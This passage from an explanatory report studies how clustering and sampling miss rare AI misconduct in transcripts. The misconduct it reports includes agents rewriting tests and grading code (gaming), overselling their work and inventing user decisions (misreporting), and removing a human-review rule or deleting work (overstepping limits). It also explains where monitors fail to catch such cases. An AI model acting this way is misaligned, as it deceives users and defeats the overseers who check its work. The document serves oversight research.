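Clio also revealed many accounts using the same complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts reselling access to Claude. Some abusers had varied their wording enough to evade simple text matching, but their requests still had similar meanings. Tamkin and colleagues describe the spam and role-play clusters as large and say the resellers generated a large amount of traffic, so these cases don't show how small a group Clio can detect.

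The second use was monitoring launches and major events. After Anthropic released a version of Claude in October 2024 that could operate a computer, its staff ran Clio on conversations that used this ability. They used the results to refine safety measures and act against some accounts, though the paper doesn't name a specific new harm. Before the 2024 US elections, Claude first picked out conversations related to American politics or voting, and Clio clustered only those. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit. Selecting conversations first makes election misuse a larger share of what is clustered, much as sorting photographs by class did for the copyright tag, but it requires knowing roughly which conversations might contain the misuse.

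The third use was finding errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers, models that flag conversations likely to break its rules. Claude gave each of 500,000 conversations a concern score from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures correlated at 0.71, and the disagreements pointed to likely mistakes. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their résumés and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat statistics. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

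These comparisons use averages, which can hide a few serious cases. For readability, the published chart omits clusters with an average concern score below 1.75. A cluster of 100 conversations in which 18 score 5 and the rest score 1 would average 1.72, so it wouldn't appear.

### Small groups and privacy

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the system discards clusters with too few accounts or too few conversations. This protects privacy, because even a general description could identify someone if only one or two people had discussed the subject. It also removes small groups, however distinctive they are. If all 10,000 transcripts in the running example came from one company's account, the account minimum would remove every cluster.

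Tamkin and colleagues do not apply the minimums in safety runs, so a small cluster can survive there if k-means creates it. A few authorised employees can trace the results of these runs back to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* also describes this separate version.

Whether Clio gives a small group of similar conversations its own cluster depends partly on k, the number of clusters. Tamkin and colleagues keep their values of k secret because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would probably avoid forming a distinct cluster. Their cost estimate assumes 100 conversations per cluster, and *Urania* (2025) uses a simplified version of Clio that averages about 150. In clusters of that size, a group of 20 would usually be mixed with other conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is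 "not useful" for rare patterns, such as a single example of extreme misuse.

In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. Summarising reduced the rate to about 1.5%, and an automated check found no such information in the final cluster descriptions. Outside researchers have continued to look for leaks, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from Clio's output. *Urania* offers a version with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published result. This also limits the effect of a handful of conversations, so small clusters are harder to see.

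In 2026, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from published clusters. The team couldn't identify any, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. It also sometimes merges clusters that are too small, so a published cluster may combine unrelated activities.

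A developer looking for cheating in its own benchmark runs has no users to protect, so it can keep every cluster. The choice of facet is the more serious problem for that purpose.

### Topic and conduct

Clio usually groups conversations by what the user wanted rather than by what the model did, such as cheating. Here are four imaginary transcripts, each with two possible summaries.

| Transcript | What the user asked for | How the agent passed the tests |
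|---|---|---|
| A | A function that reads dates | Wrote a working function |
| B | A function that reads dates | Rewrote the tests to accept anything |
| C | A correction to the tax on invoices | Rewrote the tests to accept anything |
| D | A correction to the tax on invoices | Fixed the calculation |

Clustering by topic uses the first summary and groups A with B and C with D, so each cheat ends up next to an honest run on the same task. One trick used on many different tasks therefore forms no cluster of its own. A better embedding or clustering algorithm can't fix this, because A and B have identical first summaries before embedding. Clustering by conduct uses the second summary and groups B with C.

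The search-spam network was visible because the misconduct was in the users' requests. Clio's other published cases of abuse also concern how people used Claude. These cases are good evidence that clustering can expose organised misuse by people, but weak evidence that it can expose a model's own cheating.

Colouring each topic cluster by how often a classifier detected cheating in it would partly solve this problem. It would work well if cheating were concentrated in a few topics, but if it were spread thinly, every cluster would have nearly the same colour. It also requires a classifier that can already recognise the behaviour, and a person with one could simply read the flagged transcripts. In the research version, Anthropic also hides any combination of categories with too few users, so a single case of cheating in a cluster might not appear in the count.

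### Asking about the model's behaviour

The more direct solution is to change the question, which Clio's design allows. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) asked which values Claude showed in its responses, such as "transparency" or "healthy boundaries". They started with 700,000 conversations from February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. Claude identified 3,307 distinct values in them, and human reviewers judged its results accurate 98.8% of the time.

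Three quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04% of the conversations, or at most about 123 of them. Some of these rare values were undesirable, and through them the researchers found possible jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety training. They passed these cases to Anthropic's safety staff.

This is the best evidence here that a Clio-like system can reveal rare conduct. The researchers clustered distinct values instead of conversations, which probably helped, because a value that appeared 100 times counted as much in the grouping as "helpfulness", which appeared in 23.4% of conversations. But they don't report how many jailbreaks they missed, and they removed values found in only one or a few conversations.

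Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, chose a type of harm in advance. They had 1.5 million conversations rated for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, make value judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe rating, but fewer than one in 1,000 conversations received it. They then clustered descriptions of the behaviour and found more specific patterns within these categories, such as Claude enthusiastically confirming users' beliefs that they were being persecuted, or writing romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word.

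Asking about conduct can also produce false alarms. Anthropic warns that if Claude is asked what the model did wrong, it will find a fault in every conversation, however minor. In the running example, Claude would also find faults in the 9,980 honest transcripts, which could easily make the 20 cheating ones hard to find. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or selecting conversations with a separate classifier before clustering. The prompts for cluster titles make exaggeration more likely because they tell Claude to slightly prefer names that clearly describe harm.

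The clusters are also unreliable for counting behaviours. Claude may describe one behaviour in several ways, which splits it across clusters, and a second run on the same data will give different groups. Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence by sorting conversations into fixed categories, and using open-ended clusters only to explore what each category contains. Anthropic's *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) had already used fixed categories, matching conversations to a standard list of occupational tasks. Repeating the analysis with Clio's own clusters gave similar results on broad questions, such as which occupations use AI most.

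In 2026 Anthropic let outside groups write the questions for the first time. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each received results from about 250,000 conversations. They studied collaboration, users' feelings and time saved on programming, not misconduct by the model. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The teams had tested their questions on WildChat, but some that worked there failed on Claude traffic. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

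Researchers can check some descriptions of a coding agent's work against what the agent did. In a study of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic compared a model's labels with automatic records of each session. The records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. A similar check could confirm that an agent had edited a test file, but someone would still have to decide whether the edit was cheating.

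## Why rare strategies disappear when transcripts are grouped

Even when the summaries describe an agent's conduct, a rare strategy may never show up as a group. A typical pipeline samples transcripts, summarises each one, clusters the summaries and titles each cluster. The 20 cheats in the running example can be lost at any of these steps, and simple arithmetic shows roughly how likely that is.

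### Drawing the sample

If a share p of all transcripts contains a strategy, one random draw misses it with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent draws all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If 0.2% of transcripts contain a cheat, a sample of 100 has an 82% chance of containing none. That chance falls to 37% for 500 transcripts and 14% for 1,000.

The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for this calculation. If n random transcripts contain no cases, we can be 95% confident that the prevalence is below about 3/n. The rule comes from setting the formula above to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms, since ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small. Someone who reads 300 transcripts and finds no cheating can therefore rule out only rates above about 1%, five times the true rate in the example. They would need about 1,500 transcripts to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one that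 contains cheating.

A person reading every transcript can spot a cheat that appears only once, but a single example can't form a cluster. If 1 in 500 transcripts contains the cheat, a sample from a large pool would need about 4,600 transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least five examples.

The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but in practice they tend to clump. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. After a session with such an episode, the next session in the same project had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. Clumping matters most when people sample whole projects. Suppose the 10,000 transcripts come from 100 projects of equal size and all 20 cheats are in one project. A team that reads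 all 1,000 transcripts from ten random projects has a 90% chance of seeing no cheats.

Ordinary sampling usually misses much rarer strategies. If a model does something in one run in a million, a test of 100,000 runs will miss it about 90% of the time, yet 100 million runs in real use would contain about 100 cases. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling, a method borrowed from physics. They draw text from an altered distribution that produces the rare event more often, then weight each result by how much more or less likely it was under the original model. They used this to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. The method needs a formula that scores each output for the event in question, which exists for readability but not for a form of cheating that nobody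 has thought of.

### One command among hundreds

Even if the sample includes all 20 cheats, a language model still has to summarize each transcript in a sentence or two, and the cheating step may be a tiny part of the run.

A reward hack can be a tiny part of a transcript. HackBench, a test set from *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, October 2026), contains 169 transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research, all with at least one reward hack. In one type of hack, the agent edits the grading code to keep its best result instead of the average. The median transcript has 264 commands and more than a million characters, but only one hacking command. Some transcripts have many more hacking commands, up to 383.

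The researchers asked eight models to read each transcript and list the commands that were hacks. The best, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the hacks on average, and 70% of the commands it listed were hacks. The weakest, GLM-5.2, found 33%. The researchers told these models to look for reward hacking, whereas a summariser usually gets only a general question about what the agent did. But naming the exact command is harder than mentioning in a summary that the agent changed the grading.

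The scores warrant some caution. In 128 of the 169 transcripts the hack is synthetic: a model inserted the commands into an honest run and adjusted the later output to match. A model also did the first screening for the 41 natural hacks, so any that were too subtle for it to detect are missing. Because every transcript contains a hack, the test can't measure how often a monitor would flag an honest agent.

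As a rough guide, about 15 of the 20 cheats would still be recognisable if summaries mentioned the cheating as often as Claude Opus 5 located it, and about seven would be at GLM-5.2's rate. The other summaries would describe an ordinary programming task, so the clustering algorithm could not separate them from summaries of honest runs.

Some text may be cut before a model reads the transcript. To keep long sessions manageable, Tang and colleagues kept only the beginning and end of long agent turns, with a limit of 5,000 characters per turn in short sessions and 500 in very long ones. They kept the developers' messages in full, which suits a study of complaints. In a search for cheating, the same cut could remove the only command that shows it.

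Summarising every action separately avoids this problem, because the edit to the test file gets its own summary. But at 264 commands per transcript, the 10,000 runs would produce 2.64 million summaries, and fewer than one in 100,000 would describe one of the 20 edits.

### Why k-means prefers even splits

Consider a k-means cluster made up of two groups, with a and b members, whose averages are a distance d apart. The common centre lies between the two averages, closer to that of the larger group. Its distance from the first group's average is bd/(a + b), and from the second's it is ad/(a + b). Giving each group its own centre therefore lowers the sum of squared distances, which k-means tries to minimise, by

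$$a\left(\frac{bd}{a+b}\right)^2+b\left(\frac{ad}{a+b}\right)^2=\frac{ab}{a+b}\,d^2$$

The factor ab/(a + b) is largest when the groups are equal in size, and it is never larger than the smaller group.

In a cluster of 1,000 runs that includes all 20 cheats, separating the 20 from the other 980 gives a factor of 19.6. Cutting the cluster into two halves of 500 gives 250, almost 13 times as much. Because the distance is squared, separating the cheats is the better split only if they lie more than about 3.6 times as far from the rest as the two halves lie from each other.

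If the runs follow a bell curve along the direction in which they vary most, the averages of the two halves are about 1.6 standard deviations apart. To meet this condition, the cheats would have to be about 5.7 standard deviations from the rest. The two halves may differ only in something trivial, such as task length.

It gets much harder if the 20 cheats belong to ten topics and each topic has its own cluster of 1,000 runs.

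| Split of a 1,000-run cluster | Factor ab/(a + b) | Distance needed to beat an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 250 | – |
| 20 cheats and 980 others | 19.6 | 3.6 times |
| 2 cheats and 998 others | 2.0 | 11.2 times |

The 20 cheats could still form a joint cluster, but only if each is closer to that cluster's centre than to the centre of its own topic. Suppose all ten topics are the same distance T apart, and cheating moves a summary by a distance C in a direction unrelated to the topic. The cheats still differ in topic, so each is about 0.67T from their common centre. The joint cluster can last only if C is greater than 0.67T. Leaving the subject of the task out of the summaries helps because it makes T smaller.

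K-means and related methods tend to produce clusters of similar size even when the real groups differ greatly in size, as *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) explains. Researchers call this the uniform effect. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a paper on speech recognition, credits the observation to work from 2006 and describes how it happens. The centre of a small group gradually moves into a large one, leaving the small group without a good centre of its own.

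The result also depends on the starting centres, because k-means gradually improves its initial grouping and can stop before it finds the best one. If it starts from 100 transcripts picked at random, there is only an 18% chance that at least one of them shows cheating. A common variant, k-means++, spreads the starting centres far apart, so a distant group is more likely to get one.

Asking for more clusters helps to some extent. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) gives a small example with one large group and two small ones. With the number of clusters, k, set to the true number, 3, k-means gets the groups wrong. With k set to 6, it finds both small groups but splits the large one into four.

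By the same arithmetic, if the 20 cheats are in a cluster of 100, splitting them off gives a factor of 16 and an even split gives 25, so the cheats now need to be only 1.25 times as far away. But dividing 10,000 transcripts into clusters of 100 produces 100 clusters, nearly all of them ordinary work cut into arbitrary pieces, and someone has to look through them. Smaller clusters also help only if the 20 cheats land in the same one.

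### Minimum sizes and noise

Many pipelines discard small clusters to protect privacy, as Clio's research version does, or to keep the list short. Even a minimum cluster size of five can be too high after sampling and summarising have removed some cases. A sample of 2,500 transcripts would contain about five of the 20 cheating transcripts, and if the summaries mentioned the cheating in 73% of those, fewer than four would still be recognisable at the clustering step.

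Unlike k-means, density-based methods such as HDBSCAN don't favor clusters of similar size, so they can keep a tight group of 20 transcripts separate from a group of 5,000. But if they label the cheating transcripts as noise, those transcripts get no title, and a report that lists only clusters omits them.

The transcripts that HDBSCAN leaves unclustered as noise can still be worth reading. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 transcripts are noise and all 20 cheats are among them. Someone reading the noise in random order would reach the first cheat at about the 95th transcript on average, compared with the 476th when reading all 10,000 in random order. The benefit disappears if the cheats were absorbed into large clusters, which is likely when their summaries look like those of honest runs.

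### Titles written from 30 transcripts

A cluster may contain the cheats without anyone knowing, because a model usually writes the title from a small selection of its members. Take the 1,000-run cluster with 20 cheats again, and suppose the model sees 30 members chosen at random. The chance that it sees no cheat is

$$0.98^{30}\approx 0.55$$

The model that titles the cluster sees exactly one cheat about a third of the time, and two or more only 12% of the time. If it reads 29 descriptions of ordinary repairs and one of a rewritten test, it will probably write a title about repairs, which accurately describes the cluster. If only two of the 1,000 runs are cheats, the chance that it sees neither is 94%.

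Showing the model 50 members instead of fewer still leaves a 36% chance that it sees none of the 20 cheats, and when it does see some, they remain about 2% of what it reads. Telling it to report any unusual member as well as the main theme would help more, but it would then report many harmless oddities. A person who opens five random transcripts to check the title has a 90% chance of seeing only honest ones.

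### Reading the odd runs first

Runs can be unusual for many innocent reasons, such as a tool crash, a user writing in a rare language, or a task that takes ten times as long as the others. Ranking transcripts by how unusual they are, to offset clustering's bias towards typical ones, can therefore put innocent runs near the top.

Suppose a ranking does quite well and puts half of the cheats among the 500 oddest transcripts. Cheating is then ten times as common in that selection as in the full set, but 490 of the 500 transcripts are harmless. A reviewer would read about 45 transcripts on average before reaching the first cheat, compared with 476 in the full set. This improvement depends on the cheats being odd.

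Transcripts that share a rare strategy may not be outliers. Many outlier scores measure the distance to an item's nearest neighbours, and the transcripts of 20 agents that all rewrote their tests in the same way are one another's neighbours. The more consistent the strategy, the more normal each transcript looks by this measure. Choosing transcripts to be as different from one another as possible has a similar weakness, because most of the transcripts it picks are isolated oddities. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, this method was slower on average than random order at reaching a first confirmed case.

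### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A team that has read some of its transcripts can estimate how much it is missing. The usual tool is the Good-Turing estimate, which ecologists use for undiscovered species and linguists use for unseen words. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and largely credited the idea to Alan Turing, who had developed it while working on the Enigma code, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025).

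Let n be the number of observations and N₁ the number of types that appeared exactly once. The estimated probability that the next observation belongs to a type not yet seen is

$$\hat{M}_0=\frac{N_1}{n}$$

If we remove each transcript in turn and check whether its strategy appears in any of the others, only the strategies that appeared once will be missing. N₁/n is therefore the share of transcripts whose strategy would have been new given all the others.

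For example, suppose a team sorts 500 random transcripts by strategy. Fifteen strategies appear once, five appear twice and the others appear more often. The estimate is 15/500, so about 3% of all transcripts should show a strategy that isn't on the team's list. One of the 95% intervals that Chang and colleagues compare also uses N₂, the number of types seen twice:

$$\frac{N_1}{n}\pm1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{N_1+2N_2}}{n}$$

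Here the square root is 5, and the interval runs from about 1% to 5%, or roughly 100 to 500 transcripts in the full set of 10,000.

The estimate covers the share of transcripts, not the number of strategies. Three hundred unseen transcripts could contain 300 harmless strategies that each appear once, or 15 strategies with 20 cases each. The estimate also doesn't show whether any of the unseen strategies is a form of cheating.

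The estimate is also unstable in small samples. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers one question 15 times. The answers fall into six clusters, three of which have only one member, so the estimate is 3/15, or 20%. If one of those three answers had come up a second time in place of one instance of the most common answer, the estimate would have dropped to 2/15, or 13%.

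If no strategy appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, but the true share may still be higher. An alternative interval in the paper by Chang and colleagues then gives an upper limit of about 3.7/n, which is closely related to the rule of three. For 500 transcripts the limit is 0.74%, well above the 0.2% of transcripts that contain the 20 cheats, so a team could easily have missed them even if its list seems complete.

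A more basic problem is that the estimate depends on what the team counts as a type. Suppose the 500 transcripts include one of the 20 cheats, along with 40 in which the agent honestly repaired an outdated test. If the coding scheme has separate categories for honest repairs and for tests rewritten to accept anything, the cheat is a type seen once and raises the estimate. If a single category called "edited the tests" covers both, it has 41 members, and neither this cheat nor any of the other 19 will count as a new type. The team can keep adding transcripts to that category without learning that it contains two strategies.

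Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) state in *Blind-Spot Mass* that merging categories of machine-learning data can only increase the number of examples in each. Coarse categories therefore give a lower bound on the share of situations that are poorly covered. In data from motion sensors, they divided 14 types of activity into 78 finer ones, using the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. The estimated share of poorly covered situations rose, although the data were the same.

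Real coding schemes do merge rare types. Tang and colleagues started with a separate category for developers who gave inconsistent instructions, then merged it into the one for underspecified instructions because the two overlapped and inconsistent instructions were so rare (0.11%). The merger was reasonable for their purpose, but the cheats in the running example are only about twice as common. They also reviewed ten records from each category to see whether it needed splitting. If 2% of a category's records belonged to a hidden type, a sample of ten would include none of them 82% of the time.

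Splitting strategies too finely causes the opposite error. If a model gives one strategy ten different labels, each label that appears only once raises the estimate.

### Rates in real coding sessions

The rate of serious misconduct outside the laboratory depends heavily on how misconduct is defined and whose sessions are examined. The most direct measurement is Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which covers 8,600 sessions from 2026. Some come from SWE-chat, a public collection of logs from developers who agreed to share them, and the rest come from Transluce's own work.

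Transluce had Claude Opus 5 judge each session for monitor evasion and overselling. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the agent's work without the user's permission, such as by changing tests so that failing code passes. Overselling means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into production. A second model then argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it.

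In SWE-chat, the judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions and severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788. In one case, an agent removed the rule that required a human review, merged its own code and then put the rule back. In another, a broken tool returned 16 empty answers to the agent's questions, and the agent invented the user's decisions and recorded them as real. Including milder cases, the rates were 14.7% for monitor evasion and 34.7% for overselling. Overselling is also a problem for clustering because a summariser that relies on the agent's closing message will repeat the false claim.

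The rates in Transluce's own sessions were much lower. Severe overselling appeared in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions and severe monitor evasion in 0.0% of 3,671. If 0.0% means no cases at all, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 0.08%, assuming the judge missed none. In SWE-chat, a single user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion. Transluce suggests this may be because that user's projects had explicit review rules for the agent to break.

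Tang and colleagues found much lower rates of serious harm using a different definition, which counted an episode only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. Of the 16,118 episodes they identified, 11 (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse, such as an agent rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. Those 11 episodes occurred in at most about one session in 1,900. The count is uncertain because the model that rated the severity of damage agreed with human experts only 64% of the time. It also leaves out anything the developer didn't notice, and successful cheating often goes unnoticed. The two studies overlap because both include sessions from SWE-chat.

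The table applies the sampling formulas to these rates, assuming independent draws.

| Behaviour | Share of sessions | Sessions needed for a 95% chance of one case | Chance that 30 sessions contain none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat | 1.9% | about 160 | 56% |
| Severe overselling in SWE-chat | 1.8% | about 170 | 58% |
| Cheating in the running example | 0.2% | about 1,500 | 94% |
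| Damage that was hard to reverse | 0.05% | about 5,600 | 98% |

Companies' own monitoring suggests that some kinds of misconduct are rarer still. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding transcripts over five months. About 1,000 conversations, or at most one in 10,000, triggered a moderate-severity alert, and many of those were deliberate tests by staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is reserved for behaviour such as coherent scheming. These figures exclude any misconduct the monitor missed.

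Severe monitor evasion is common enough in SWE-chat that a person reading sessions at random would soon find it, but clustering could still hide it. If the cases were spread evenly over the topics, a cluster of 1,000 sessions would contain 19 of them. K-means would separate those 19 rather than split the cluster into two equal halves only if they were more than about 3.7 times as far from the other sessions as the halves were from each other. The 19 would also not all be alike, because the label covers agents that switched off automatic checks, forged log entries or merged code without the required review.

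## Describing misconduct first and grouping afterwards, 2025 to 2026

Clustering misses rare strategies mainly because ordinary work outnumbers them. One way to address this is to remove most of the ordinary work first. A language model reads each transcript and writes down anything notable or wrong, and the clustering algorithm groups only these notes.

Suppose the model in the running example writes notes on all 20 cheats and on 480 honest runs that it flags as odd. The clustering algorithm then receives 500 notes instead of 10,000 summaries, and cheats make up 4% of its input instead of 0.2%. The notes also describe what the agent did, so the subject of the task affects the grouping less. But the results depend heavily on the model's reading, because a cheat without a note can't appear in any cluster. The model also needs some idea of what counts as wrong, even if nobody lists particular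 tricks.

### Docent's search and clustering

In March 2025 the AI research lab Transluce released Docent, a tool for analysing agent transcripts, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens each. Docent summarises transcripts, searches them and clusters the search results.

A search starts with a rubric, a written description of what to look for, which can be a short phrase or a long list of criteria. A language model applies the rubric to every transcript and by default returns a label, "match" or "no match", and an explanation with links to the relevant passages. Docent can then cluster the matches. Transluce's user guide *Search and Clustering* gives an example in which the user keeps only the failed runs, searches them for problems with the agent's environment, and clusters the matches to see which problems are most common. In a search for cheating, the same filter would remove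 all 20 cheats in the running example, because they passed.

The guide advises people who don't know exactly what they are looking for to start with a general rubric, such as "cases of cheating", and refine it after seeing the first results. A rubric like this can catch a trick nobody had thought of, as long as the model recognises it as cheating.

Docent's best-known result concerns InterCode, a benchmark often used to assess how well AI systems could carry out cyberattacks. Docent showed that agents were calling software packages that weren't installed. When Transluce installed them, the solve rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 68.6% to 78%. The gain equals about 30% of the earlier failures, so the fault was common, and a fairly general search was enough to find it.

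Docent also found that GPT-4o wrote nonsense about "chestnut facts" after failing a task repeatedly. Nobody would have written a rubric for that, so it is a better example of an unexpected discovery. But Transluce's announcement doesn't include the number of transcripts with such text, so we can't tell from this example how rare a behaviour Docent can find.

Transluce no longer recommends search and clustering as the main way to use Docent, though it keeps the guide online for people with saved searches. It now directs users to a plugin that lets their own coding agent write an analysis plan for a particular question. The plan can include steps in which a model reads many results together and groups or combines them. Such a plan could help find rare strategies if it groups runs by, for example, how the agent being studied got the tests to pass, but it could also miss them if it calls for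 reading only a small sample.

### Worsening mood as a pointer

Users' reactions, like a rubric, can be used to decide which transcripts deserve attention. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used these reactions to search ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. Judges first look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens. They then consider whether something ChatGPT did wrong might have caused the change, and quote their evidence. Finally, models cluster and summarise the diagnoses.

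Conversations with worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete whole rows. ChatGPT assumed so, and the user lost all of the data. In another, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours. In some cases the judges found faults that the user didn't seem to have noticed.

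A doubled rate helps find violations, but reading only the conversations where the mood worsens can still miss most of them. Suppose the mood worsens in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Reading those 1,000 would find 20 violations and miss the other 90. The violations found this way may also differ from those missed. Sheahan describes it as fortunate that the judge caught a possible scam, in which ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card. The judge had picked out the conversation because the user's messages sounded distressed, not because of the scam.

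Tracking the user's mood would often miss successful cheating, because the user would still be content. If an agent rewrites the tests and reports that they all pass, the user may thank it and discover the problem weeks later. Tang and colleagues counted developers' objections, which also misses cheating that developers haven't noticed. Most benchmark runs have no user whose mood could be tracked.

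OpenAI also tested the judges on a set of ordinary conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 better than o1, both at rating severity and on the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The higher F1 scores came from better recall. Letting a judge reason for longer also helped, but less than using a stronger model. Sheahan concludes that even o1, released about a year earlier, wasn't capable enough for this kind of auditing.

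Problems were more common in the test set than in real traffic, so its F1 scores would not apply to real traffic. A judge that catches 85% of problems and wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations has an F1 of 0.89 if half of the conversations contain a problem, but 0.25 if only one in 100 does.

The clusters reproduced known differences between models. For example, users' conversations with GPT-5 had more problems with tone and fewer untrue statements than those with GPT-4o. Sheahan reasonably treats this as a sanity check. It shows that the method can pick up widespread differences without anyone specifying what to look for, but a strategy that appears in one conversation out of 500 is much harder to find.

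### Automated grounded theory

In grounded theory, a social science method from the 1960s, researchers label incidents in their data, group the labels into categories, and keep comparing the categories with new data until they stop finding new categories. They call that point saturation. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates this procedure with a system called AutoTraceGT.

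In the first stage, open coding, a model reads a transcript in chunks of up to 50 messages and divides it into episodes. It gives each episode a label of two to five words, with the step numbers and a short quotation as evidence. The label has to name the kind of behaviour, not the literal action, so it leaves out the subject of the task. If an agent requests the same directory three times, the model is prompted to prefer "re-examines same ground without advancing" to a label that mentions directories.

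In the second stage, a model takes a batch of 30 labelled transcripts and groups the labels into categories. It writes a definition for each category, lists its members, and notes whether they come from failed runs, successful runs or both. It sets aside labels that fit no category as "underdeveloped".

A codebook manager, also a language model, then compares the batch's categories with the codebook, the list of categories built up so far. It can add a new category, merge it into an existing one, split a category or flag a problem. Its instructions are to merge whenever a compatible category exists.

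The system stops when additions make up less than a fifth of the manager's decisions in two batches in a row:

$$\frac{\text{categories added in the batch}}{\text{all decisions in the batch}}<0.2$$

A last stage uses the finished codebook to write an explanation of why runs fail.

Lu and colleagues checked the codebooks against lists of failure types that human experts compiled for three benchmarks. They also tried a simpler method where a model reads as many transcripts as it can take in at once and writes the whole codebook in one pass.

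| Benchmark | Failed runs | Human-listed types found by AutoTraceGT | Found in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 100 | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| GAIA (research and web tasks) | 50 | 73.7% | 54.5% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 50 | 90.9% | 63.6% |

AutoTraceGT also produced 17 categories that matched nothing on the experts' lists. Two graduate students judged all 17 to be real behaviours and agreed that 14 were connected with failure. In one of these, an agent announces a new plan and then carries on as before.

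However, these results concern fairly common behaviour. The paper covers more than 7,500 transcripts from six collections, but the comparison with the experts' lists uses only the 200 in the table. A behaviour that appears in one of 50 runs has a prevalence of 2% in that sample, ten times the prevalence of the cheating in the running example. All 200 runs failed, so the comparison includes no runs that passed by cheating.

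For three other collections, the team compared AutoTraceGT with ordinary clustering. They embedded the first half of each transcript, used k-means to form ten clusters, and tested how well the clusters predicted whether the run would eventually fail. They made the same prediction from the categories in AutoTraceGT's codebook. The table gives the AUROC when GPT-5-mini wrote the codebook.

| Collection | Clusters of transcripts | AutoTraceGT categories |
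|---|---|---|
| Customer service (Tau-Bench) | 0.687 | 0.624 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Agent) | 0.767 | 0.770 |
| Web browsing (Go-Browse) | 0.620 | 0.751 |

Describing the behaviour first helped a lot with web browsing, made almost no difference in software engineering and gave worse results in customer service. Failure is common in all three collections (40% to 92% of runs), so a method can predict failure reasonably well from common behaviours alone.

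### Why saturation comes too early for rare strategies

AutoTraceGT usually stops after reading a small part of a collection. With GPT-5-mini, a complete codebook took three batches for the customer service runs, four for web browsing and six for software engineering, or between 90 and 180 transcripts out of about 2,000. This keeps the cost down to between $0.74 and $1.91 per codebook. One software engineering codebook went through ten versions, which at one batch per version means 300 transcripts. Even after 300 random transcripts, the chance that a strategy with a prevalence of 0.5% has not appeared is

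$$(1-0.005)^{300}\approx 0.22$$

The table gives the chance for other prevalences and sample sizes.

| Prevalence | Unseen after 90 | Unseen after 180 | Unseen after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 16% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 64% | 41% | 22% |
| 0.2% | 84% | 70% | 55% |

The stopping rule can't detect this problem because a strategy that hasn't appeared doesn't affect the number of additions. A low rate of additions suggests that the next batch will bring few new categories, but the other 1,700 transcripts may still contain many rare ones. The threshold is also rather loose. If the manager makes 15 decisions in a batch and two add new categories, the rate is 13% and the batch counts towards stopping.

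In practice the rate was often lower. Across 12 runs on the software engineering transcripts, the median final rate was 5.6% and the highest was 16.7%. When Lu and colleagues lowered the threshold to 10%, GPT-4.1-mini had to read an average of seven more batches, or 210 transcripts. They acknowledge that their rule differs from saturation as social scientists understand it, and suggest that a future version should also depend on how many examples each category has.

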